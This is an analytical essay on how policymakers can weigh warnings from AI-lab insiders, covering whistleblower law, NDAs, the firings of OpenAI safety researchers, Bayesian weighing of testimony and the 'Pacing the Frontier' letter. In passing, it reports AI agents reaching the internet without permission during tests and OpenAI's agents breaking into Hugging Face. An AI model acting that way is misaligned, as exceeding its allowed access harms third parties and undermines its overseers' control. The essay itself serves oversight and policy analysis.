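All of this research relies on someone eventually being able to tell whether a report was right, which is easier with fraud. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing an employer's resources. People who do this usually try to hide it, and hiding it often creates evidence. In 39% of the 2026 cases they had made false paper documents, and only 11% of cases involved no concealment. An investigator who finds a fake invoice and the matching payment has most of the evidence she needs.

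The hypothetical tester who thought forty attempts were too few isn't accusing anyone of a crime. The release may have been lawful, the documents may be genuine, and the manager who approved the release may have believed the model was safe. Investigators could confirm every fact in her complaint and still disagree about whether to call it substantiated, so a substantiation rate for complaints like hers would partly measure how strict the investigators were.

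Fraud isn't always clear-cut either. Nearly all the companies in the shareholder lawsuits settled without admitting wrongdoing, and Dyck and colleagues concede that they can't tell fraud from gross negligence or honest mistakes. They could still use a settlement of $3 million as a rough sign that a complaint had merit, but nobody has an equivalent for complaints about AI safety.

Some complaints about AI labs resemble fraud complaints, such as a claim that a company misled its investors or broke the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow. The findings about fraud should apply fairly well to these complaints, because they can be judged against a legal standard using evidence in the company's files. More complaints would fall into this group if new laws made more safety promises legally binding.

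Forecasts are the hardest kind of insider report to compare with those from other industries. Shuttle engineers could base their forecasts on thousands of earlier rockets, and NASA soon had more flights to test those forecasts against. Forecasts about superintelligence have no earlier cases to draw on. The rocket comparison works better for smaller and more frequent failures, such as AI agents getting onto the internet without permission during a test. A lab could ask its staff to predict how often this will happen in the next quarter and see which ranks were most accurate.

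How quickly insiders report also matters. The typical fraud in the ACFE study went on for 12 months before anyone detected it, and a company can often survive that. AI labs replace their models much faster, so a warning that took a year could concern a model that was long out of date. If the harm was severe enough, it would also be too late to do anything about it.

### The reports nobody made

Studies of exposed cases leave out the cases that stayed hidden. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe frauds that nobody caught, or that companies caught so early that the public never heard of them. This makes their percentages easy to misread as a measure of who knows most.

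Each group's share of exposed frauds depends on how willing its members are to speak as well as on what they know. Suppose employees know of 800 frauds and expose 40, while auditors know of 100 and expose 60. Anyone studying the 100 exposed frauds would credit auditors with 60% and employees with 40%, although employees knew of eight times as many.

Employees in the study had good reasons to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases where the employee was publicly named, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed after exposing the fraud. The people who spoke up anyway may have had unusually strong evidence or less to lose, so their reports are not a fair sample of what employees knew.

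The hospital survey avoided much of this problem by sampling staff at random, whether or not they had ever reported anything. Nearly a third had come across unsafe care. Until someone asks a random sample of AI lab employees a similar question, outsiders can't tell whether a lab with few insider reports has few problems or few people willing to report them.

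## What keeps insiders from speaking, and whom does the law protect?

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI and refused to sign its exit agreement, which would have barred him for life from criticising the company. By refusing, he risked losing equity he had already earned. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports insiders, says it was worth about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Departing staff had 60 days to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the events where they could sell their shares, so even people who kept their equity had a reason not to annoy the company.

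OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements, which Sam Altman said he should have known about. But Kokotajlo still had to obey a separate confidentiality agreement, according to *OpenAI exodus*, an account of that spring's departures. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts, while a confidentiality clause forbids revealing private facts, even if they aren't embarrassing. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the non-disparagement clause, so he could call OpenAI reckless, but he couldn't necessarily describe what he had seen there that convinced him.

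### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* carried the full text. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

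- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body;
- to let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

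The last request is the most controversial, because it would let an employee decide that the other routes had failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. These cover part of the second request. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, credited the company for dropping the non-disparagement terms, but said that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

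Seven of the 13 people who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" gave their names. Of those seven, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was listed as a current employee of an AI company.

The letter may also explain why the group's specific allegations were so thin. As Platformer noted, the signatories said their agreements forbade them from revealing more. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell whether someone who signed such an agreement has an alarming secret or only a strong opinion.

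### Why people who could speak often don't

Companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. If the law protected every disclosure about AI models, a lab could steal a rival's methods by hiring its staff, and a well-meaning employee could publish details that helped someone build a weapon. Since 2016, US law has allowed people to reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that people who reveal trade secrets in other ways risk lawsuits and prosecution.

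The invented tester who thought forty attempts were too few might therefore be protected if she told a state official that her company had broken the law, but not if she told the same official that it had lawfully released a dangerous model. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a whistleblower, but she can't be sure they would do so for her. The institute points out that even lawyers often struggle to predict how a court will apply protections that come from judges' past decisions. Staying silent is the simplest course for someone who isn't sure what she may say.

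Money can keep people quiet even without a non-disparagement clause. Staff receive much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, and anyone who loses their job usually loses the unvested shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, which few people would do. Dismissal can also threaten some staff's right to stay in the country, since a researcher in the US on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave.

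Anonymous sources can't be sure of staying anonymous. AIWI summarises press reports from February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information that later leaked. Companies are entitled to look for leaks, some of which do real damage, but the same tool would presumably identify an employee who leaked a safety warning just as easily as one who leaked a trade secret.

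Evidence on how whistleblowing affects careers is mixed. Of the six named whistleblowers AIWI has studied, three founded organisations and one, Shane Jones, still works at Microsoft, the company he complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remained unemployed. AI researchers are in such demand that many could probably recover from a dismissal. But fewer than ten companies train the most capable models, so a researcher who alarms several of them could struggle to keep doing that work.

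### The three people OpenAI fired

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported that the company added on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. In the same statement, OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never fired anyone for doing so. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reported that the company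 described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and praised their willingness to challenge ideas.

The researchers had published a four-page letter the day before. In it, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to the news site The Information, and wrote that they didn't believe they had exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. They feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending or restricting METR's work. They also said the company's communications about the firings were making current employees afraid to speak.

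Forlini reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

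Wang said OpenAI's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting work, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but nobody did. She said she then opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Her request to IT, her opening of the email and her report should all have left timestamps, so her account is probably the easiest of the three to check.

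OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR. That doesn't contradict Korbak, who was describing a private conversation. OpenAI may be withholding details to protect its former employees' privacy, or because its case is weak. The researchers know what they did but not necessarily why OpenAI fired them, so Balesni's claim that it was for "prioritizing safety" is an inference.

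Both accounts could also be partly right, since a company may discover a real violation by someone it already wanted to fire. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules. The dismissals would look like retaliation if it usually gives people a warning for sharing a document with an approved assessor, but not if it fires salespeople for comparable violations.

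The timing is suspicious but proves little. Turner, Scorah and Koch point out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside evaluator. But raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job, so almost any safety researcher a company dismisses will have raised one recently.

The same problem makes it hard to interpret earlier cases. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent the board a memo about poor security. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, relays Aschenbrenner's account that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo. OpenAI said it had not fired him over his concerns. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It accused her of sexual discrimination against a male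 employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that employees will draw their own conclusions because almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. They are right about the effect on colleagues, which doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's stated reasons were true.

One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far, since OpenAI included METR in its November pilot for outside assessors. But OpenAI's staff may not speak to METR as freely as Korbak did.

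### Whom does the law protect?

A protected disclosure is a report that legally protects the person who makes it from retaliation. To qualify, it must meet three conditions, which concern who makes the report, what it is about and who receives it. An insider can easily meet two of them and miss the third.

California's SB 53 protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it probably excludes a pretraining researcher who comes across something alarming during other work. The definition does not mention contractors, unpaid advisers or former staff. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier draft would have protected contractors too. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025)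 reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

To be protected, a covered employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. She may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include reporters or organisations such as METR, so SB 53 would not have protected Korbak and Balesni for what they told METR, however serious the subject.

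Other employees can often use an older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of any law to the government or inside the company. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, breaching one can now violate the law. A pretraining researcher who reports that her lab skipped a test it had promised in its framework should have protection, even though she isn't a covered employee. She would have much less protection if the lab had never promised to run the test.

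No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers in the US. Congress has passed separate laws for railways, food and other industries, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report shareholder fraud at listed companies. Google and Meta staff have long had that protection, and Anthropic staff gained it with the company's share sale in November 2026. The act protects staff who report that their company lied to investors, but not those who report a dangerous model that the company has described honestly.

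The EU protects far more kinds of people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers employees, contractors, suppliers' workers, board members, volunteers and former staff, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Companies can't use confidentiality agreements to remove these protections. People may report to the company or to an authority, and may go public if neither acts in time or the danger is imminent. But the report generally has to concern a breach of the Act. A researcher in San Francisco may also find it hard to rely on these protections, because European countries apply them through their own national laws.

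The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill the main gap in US law by protecting employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December 2026 that Congress was still considering what to include in that bill, so the amendment was not yet law.

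| Group | SB 53 | California's section 1102.5 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives and directors | Executives who manage these risks; not outside directors | Executives; probably not outside directors | Yes, both | Executives, as employees |
| Model researchers | Only if managing these risks is part of the job | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
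| Data workers at a supplier | No | Only against their own employer | Yes | In the defence-bill version, if they count as contractors |
| Outside assessors | No | Only against their own employer | Probably | In the defence-bill version, if they count as contractors |
| Former staff | Not mentioned | Mainly for what happened while they were employed | Yes | Depends on the final text |

The "substantial and specific" standard has covered federal government employees for decades. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only state that protects more than reports of lawbreaking, though the Institute for Law & AI finds a similar rule in Illinois. New York's law also covers former employees and individual contractors, so a data worker there may have better protection than one in California.

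British law also protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, which matters because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would let victims of crime or workplace harassment speak freely even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement. In the annual Orwell lecture, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive who wrote a critical memoir, said this did not go far enough and called for a ban on such agreements, including existing ones (Bot Mutiny, *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective*, 2026). She said she couldn't discuss her own case. Meta disputes her book and legal claims.

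### What the labs promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that reports about that officer's own conduct would go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that discouraged people from raising safety concerns in public.

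OpenAI has since updated its policy, after similar steps by Anthropic, and The Information judged that OpenAI's version went further. Google and Meta have company-wide codes of conduct that forbid retaliation in general terms. The codes cover topics from bribery to harassment, so an employee worried about a model may not be sure they apply.

SB 53 has made the companies' internal reporting processes more alike. Large developers must now give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could keep doubts from disappearing before they reach senior management. But no lab is known to have accepted the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, which is to let staff publish confidential information about risks if all other ways of raising them fail.

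The companies' lobbying gives some reason to be cautious about their promises. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI didn't name, sent a cease-and-desist letter.

A company's promise also protects employees less reliably than a law does, because the company can rewrite its own policy and usually decides for itself whether a manager has broken it. OpenAI's statement that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns could be true even if the three researchers' account is entirely accurate, as long as the company classifies what they did as mishandling information.

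### AIWI's 22 cases

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and has published 22, six involving named people and 16 involving anonymous sources. The named cases go back to 2018 and include those of Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents; Timnit Gebru, whose research on AI risks was blocked by Google's management; and Jack Poulson, who resigned over a censored search engine that Google was building for China. Only Kokotajlo's case, which AIWI groups with the other "Right to Warn" signatories, began at a company founded to build advanced AI.

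AIWI reports that most people in the named cases raised their concerns internally first. It lists an internal stage for four of the six (Krupski, Poulson, Gebru and Jones). Six is a very small sample, and the finding does not cover the 16 anonymous cases. The journalist quoted earlier also found that most of his sources had already tried to raise the problem at work.

All 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Those two companies may have more problems than the others, have more unhappy staff, or attract more reporters. AIWI did not contact the companies, and at least one of its summaries overstates the original reporting. AIWI writes that more than 30 xAI workers reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material, but only 12 of the workers Business Insider interviewed mentioned sexually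 explicit material of any kind.

AIWI also found that all six named cases had some effect on the company concerned. But it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and people rarely hear about whistleblowers who were ignored, so the finding doesn't show that speaking up always works.

### How the barriers distort what policymakers hear

Because of these barriers, the insiders who speak aren't representative of those who know about the risks. Former staff speak more openly than current staff, so evidence from named sources tends to be out of date. People with savings, a secure visa or a job offer elsewhere can take risks that their colleagues can't. A committee can't easily question anonymous sources or judge their motives.

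The barriers also change what people say. Confidentiality agreements cover test results, logs and emails, the evidence that others could most easily check, but restrict opinions much less. A cautious former employee may therefore leave out the facts and offer only a judgement that the company is irresponsible, or a forecast of disaster. When a warning lacks details, policymakers should ask what the speaker has signed before concluding that it has no basis. Non-disparagement terms bias what former employees say in the company's favour, because they restrict criticism but not praise.

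Silence from insiders can be weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose 20 people at a lab know about a serious problem, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it outside the company. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. A regulator who initially put the chance of such a problem at 50% should lower it only to 40% after hearing nothing.

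With better protection, silence would be much stronger evidence that nothing is wrong. If each person's chance of reporting the problem rose to 20%, all 20 would stay quiet only about 1% of the time, and a regulator who heard nothing could lower the estimated chance that the problem exists from 50% to about 1%. Real colleagues influence one another, so the effect would be smaller. But a lab with nothing to hide would still benefit from better protection, because its staff's silence would count in its favour.

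## How much weight should each group's word carry?

When an insider does speak, policymakers have to decide how much to believe her. They can apply four tests to any statement, whether it comes from a chief executive or a data worker.

- *Access*: could she have seen or heard the thing she describes?
- *Competence*: does she know enough to interpret it?
- *Interest*: what does she stand to gain or lose by saying it?
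- *Checkability*: could somebody else find out whether she is right?

How much weight an insider's observation deserves depends mostly on their access, because something like reading a date off a log takes little skill. Competence matters much more when they judge whether something is adequate. Self-interest can distort any claim, but it does the most damage when nobody can check the claim, which is true of many judgements of adequacy.

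### What courts ask of a witness

American courts have long used versions of these tests. The Federal Rules of Evidence apply to trials in federal courts. A legislative committee doesn't have to follow them, but they are a useful guide to how second-hand and self-serving statements can mislead.

Under Rule 602, ordinary witnesses may testify only about things they know personally. In a note printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 602. Need for Personal Knowledge*, the drafters explained that a witness to a visible event must have had the chance to observe it. This requirement is easy to meet, since the witness's own word that she was there can be enough. William Saunders would have met it when he described his own access to OpenAI's models, but not necessarily when he described his colleagues' access.

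The rules on opinion cover competence. An expert may give an opinion about events she never saw, but the side that calls her must show that she probably has enough facts, uses a reliable method, and has applied it properly. The invented tester who thought forty attempts were too few could meet that standard by showing her arithmetic. Evan Hubinger would have trouble meeting it with his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because nobody has a tested method for producing such a number. A committee can still consider his estimate as the opinion of someone who has thought hard about the subject.

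Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, and if a story has passed through several people, each statement in the chain needs its own exception. The allegations about Sam Altman's time at Y Combinator, which reached OpenAI's board through Mira Murati and then Ilya Sutskever, would have been hard to admit under this rule. A committee can be less strict because, unlike a jury, it doesn't have to decide on the evidence in front of it. It can use hearsay, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's largely correct claim about GPT-4 in India, to work out whom to call next.

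What an employee says about her job while she still has it doesn't count as hearsay when someone uses it against her company. If she says the same thing a week after resigning, that rule no longer applies.

Courts also accept routine business records if someone with knowledge made them at or near the time of the events. A missing entry can be evidence that something didn't happen, but only if the business regularly recorded such things. An empty complaints log would prove little at a company like Boeing, where employees preferred to tell their managers. A lawyer who offers a summary of records too long to read in court must let the other side examine the originals. System cards summarise many test records, and outsiders rarely get to see the originals.

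One of these rules changed on 1 December 2026, under an amendment that Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent to Congress in April. Suppose a contractor tells a friend that a lab stopped a test early, and later testifies that the test ran in full. Under the old rule, a federal jury could generally use the earlier remark only as a reason to doubt his testimony, unless he had made it under oath in an earlier proceeding. Now the jury can also treat the remark as evidence of what happened. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains the difference. The change makes sense for cases like this one, because the contractor was probably less guarded with his friend than in court.

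### Grading the source and the report separately

Intelligence analysts handle a similar problem by giving two grades. *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, by pangearesearch, describes NATO's version, in which a letter rates the source's history and a number rates the particular report. A report marked B2 comes from a source with a strong track record and fits with other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it.

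Grading the source and the information separately is better than giving one combined grade, because a trustworthy person can pass on a false rumour and a stranger can hand over a genuine log. People often merge the two when they argue about whether a whistleblower is "credible".

Most AI insiders speak publicly only once, so they have no earlier claims that anyone has checked. Their letter would usually be F, which means their reliability can't be judged, and the number then matters much more than the letter. Companies do have track records. After Microsoft's mistaken denial about the Indian test, an analyst might lower its letter, but would still have to grade its next denial on the evidence for that denial.

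### How to combine several statements

The NATO grades don't tell an analyst how much three B2 reports and a denial add up to. A rule from probability theory, called Bayes' rule, does:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The likelihood ratio of a statement is the probability that someone would make it if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim is false.

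Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee hears a rumour that a lab cut a safety test short. Such rumours are often wrong, so the committee starts by giving this one a 20% chance of being true.

The tester who ran the test then confirms the rumour. The committee thinks there was a 50% chance she would confirm it if it were true, since many people in her position would keep quiet, and a 5% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the odds to 2.5 and the probability to 71%.

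Next, an executive denies the claim. The committee thinks he was 90% likely to deny it if it were true and 99% likely if it were false. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, so the probability that the claim is true falls only to 69%. The committee learns little from his denial, even if it doesn't think he is lying, because he would almost certainly have denied the claim either way.

A colleague who heard the story from the tester then repeats it to the committee. He would have repeated it whether or not she was right, so the ratio is about 1.

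Finally, a contractor who helped run the test produces a message he sent his supplier that week, in which he wrote that the lab had told him to stop three days early. He didn't learn this from the tester. The lab might have had an innocent reason, such as moving the rest of the work to its own staff, so the committee gives the message a ratio of 5.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
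|---|---|---|---|
| The rumour | Starting point | 0.25 | 20% |
| The tester confirms it | 10 | 2.5 | 71% |
| An executive denies it | 0.91 | 2.3 | 69% |
| A colleague repeats the tester's account | About 1 | 2.3 | 69% |
| A contractor's dated message supports it | 5 | 11.4 | 92% |

Counting the colleague as a second witness is the most tempting mistake. If the committee had also given him a ratio of 10, it would have reached 96% before hearing from the contractor, based on what one person saw. Judges may exclude evidence for a similar reason, when it needlessly repeats what the jury has already heard.

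Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, so a committee should check how much its answer depends on them. The final figure would be 77% if the tester's ratio were 3 instead of 10, and 71% if the committee had started at 5% instead of 20%. Either way, the claim would be more likely true than not. The arithmetic is useful mainly because it makes people ask how likely they would have been to hear the same statement if it were false.

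The 92% applies only to the claim that the lab cut the test short. None of these witnesses has said whether the shorter test was good enough.

### Why a biased adviser can't say much

The executive's denial was nearly worthless as evidence because he had a stake in the matter. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed the general problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an adviser knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and the two want somewhat different outcomes. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the decision-maker can't check it but knows which way the adviser is biased.

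Suppose the risk from a model is somewhere between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and a regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the risk. A safety researcher knows the risk but wants the rules to be 10 points stricter than the regulator does. If he believed her numbers, she would add 10 to each of them. He would realise this and subtract 10, so she would add 20, and so on. As a result, he can never learn the exact risk from her numbers.

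She can still send a cruder message. Their best option is for her to say "low" when the risk is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The regulator then sets the rules at the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". When the risk is exactly 30, she would like rules of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30 she prefers the result of saying "low", and above 30 the result of saying "high", so she has no reason to lie.

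If the adviser is instead an executive who wants the rules to be 10 points laxer, the same reasoning implies that he says "high" only when the risk is above 70. The regulator should then set the rules at 85 if the executive says "high", compared with 65 if the researcher says it. If the executive says "low", the regulator should set them at 35, compared with 15 for the researcher. Each adviser is more informative when speaking against their own leaning.

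The regulator learns less from the adviser as their aims move further apart. In this version of the model, it learns nothing once those aims differ by 25 points or more.

Real advisers are usually more informative than the model suggests, because some of their statements can be checked and some lies are crimes. Real regulators are also less sure which way an adviser leans. But the model is a good reason not to read much into small differences between insiders' estimates, such as those that Jacob Coxon and Alex Turner gave the New York City Council.

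### When is a warning against the speaker's interest?

Federal courts make an exception to the hearsay rule for some statements that hurt the speaker, if the speaker isn't available to testify. The statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. This tests sincerity, and a sincere person, as Coxon seems to be, can still be wrong.

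The executive in the example shows how strong such a statement can be. If he had a 90% chance of denying a true claim and a 99% chance of denying a false one, his chance of not denying the claim was 10% if it was true and 1% if it was false. Admitting it, or even refusing to comment, would therefore have had a likelihood ratio of 10, as high as for the tester who ran the test.

Committees should be careful about what they treat as an admission, though. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent before. If politicians treated all new safeguards as admissions, labs would have a reason to delay adding them.

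The bigger difficulty is that a lab may gain from sounding alarming. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this argument about Dario Amodei's September 2026 plan for slowing AI, which calls for outside evaluators inside every frontier lab, common rules for labs in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Karpf, who has spent years critiquing essays by technology executives, thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, the government would make Anthropic's rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale.

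In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says he thinks the cynical view is plainly wrong. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no ties to a company, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also found a record of Amodei debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei didn't work in technology.

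Alexander's argument about sincerity is much stronger than Karpf's, and Karpf mostly concedes the point. But someone who is sincerely afraid can still prefer the remedies that suit his company, perhaps without noticing. Policymakers should therefore weigh an executive's warning separately from his proposals. Amodei's long record of worrying about AI supports his warning, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's testing methods are the right ones to impose on everyone else.

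People who dismiss the warnings can have interests too. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have helped spread the story that safety concerns are a ploy, because they want AI to stay unregulated. Executives don't all gain from the same message. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced himself from calls for a coordinated slowdown and said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). A slowdown might suit a company in the lead better than one trying to catch up.

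An alarming statement deserves less weight when it also makes the product look good. When OpenAI announced Astra's "Critical" rating, it gave a warning but also told customers that the model was extremely capable. Its disclosure that staff let the test continue after the June alert did not promote the model, so that admission deserves much more weight.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest statement by lab insiders so far, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It said that leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It also said that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. It asked the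 US government to support an international effort to build "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a page on the code-sharing site GitHub by akrolsmir (2026), preserves the list as it stood that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of each company's staff that had signed by that first evening. Trask took his staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they are rough.

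| Company | Signatories in the 28 July copy | Share of all signatories | Estimated share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The 1,324 signatories endorsed a judgement and a request. The text they signed describes no test, log or decision that any of them had seen, so their signatures should not be treated as witness accounts. The signatories included chief scientists, but also a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive, who may have known little more about the models than a well-informed outsider.

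The signers' opinions weren't independent either. They had all just read about Hugging Face, as had everyone else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, so an Anthropic employee who added her name was agreeing with her chief executive. She may well have meant it, but she took less of a risk than someone who contradicts her employer, so outsiders can learn less from her signature.

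If n people each estimate something, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is about as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) people whose errors are independent. For 1,324 signatories and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten people. Doubling the number of signatories would barely change that figure. This is only an illustration, because the signatories gave no numerical estimates, but the correlation could easily be higher among people who work together.

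The broad wording also makes each signature less informative, because a name alone doesn't show what the signer thinks should be done. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, praises it for letting people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is or whether the time to act has come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the same wording played down the danger. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed and added that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive, while Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

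Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed the statement in July and gave their own warnings in September. A committee that cites the statement and then those warnings as further support is counting the same people twice.

The statement is still good evidence that many people at competing labs think governments should prepare for a slowdown. They signed even though their employers compete fiercely and many of them own shares that a slowdown could hurt. The signatures from Meta may be worth a little more than the others, given what Zuckerberg said seven weeks later. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and the statement did that well. But the committee trying to find out whether a lab cut a test short would learn more from one signatory's account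 of what happened to that test than from all the signatures together.

### Where to start with each group

The ratings below are rough initial judgements of how much weight to give a statement that nobody has corroborated yet, from someone talking about their own area of work. A good document or an independent witness should quickly override them. Former staff start with the rating of the group they left, but their accounts of how the company works become less useful as it changes its rules.

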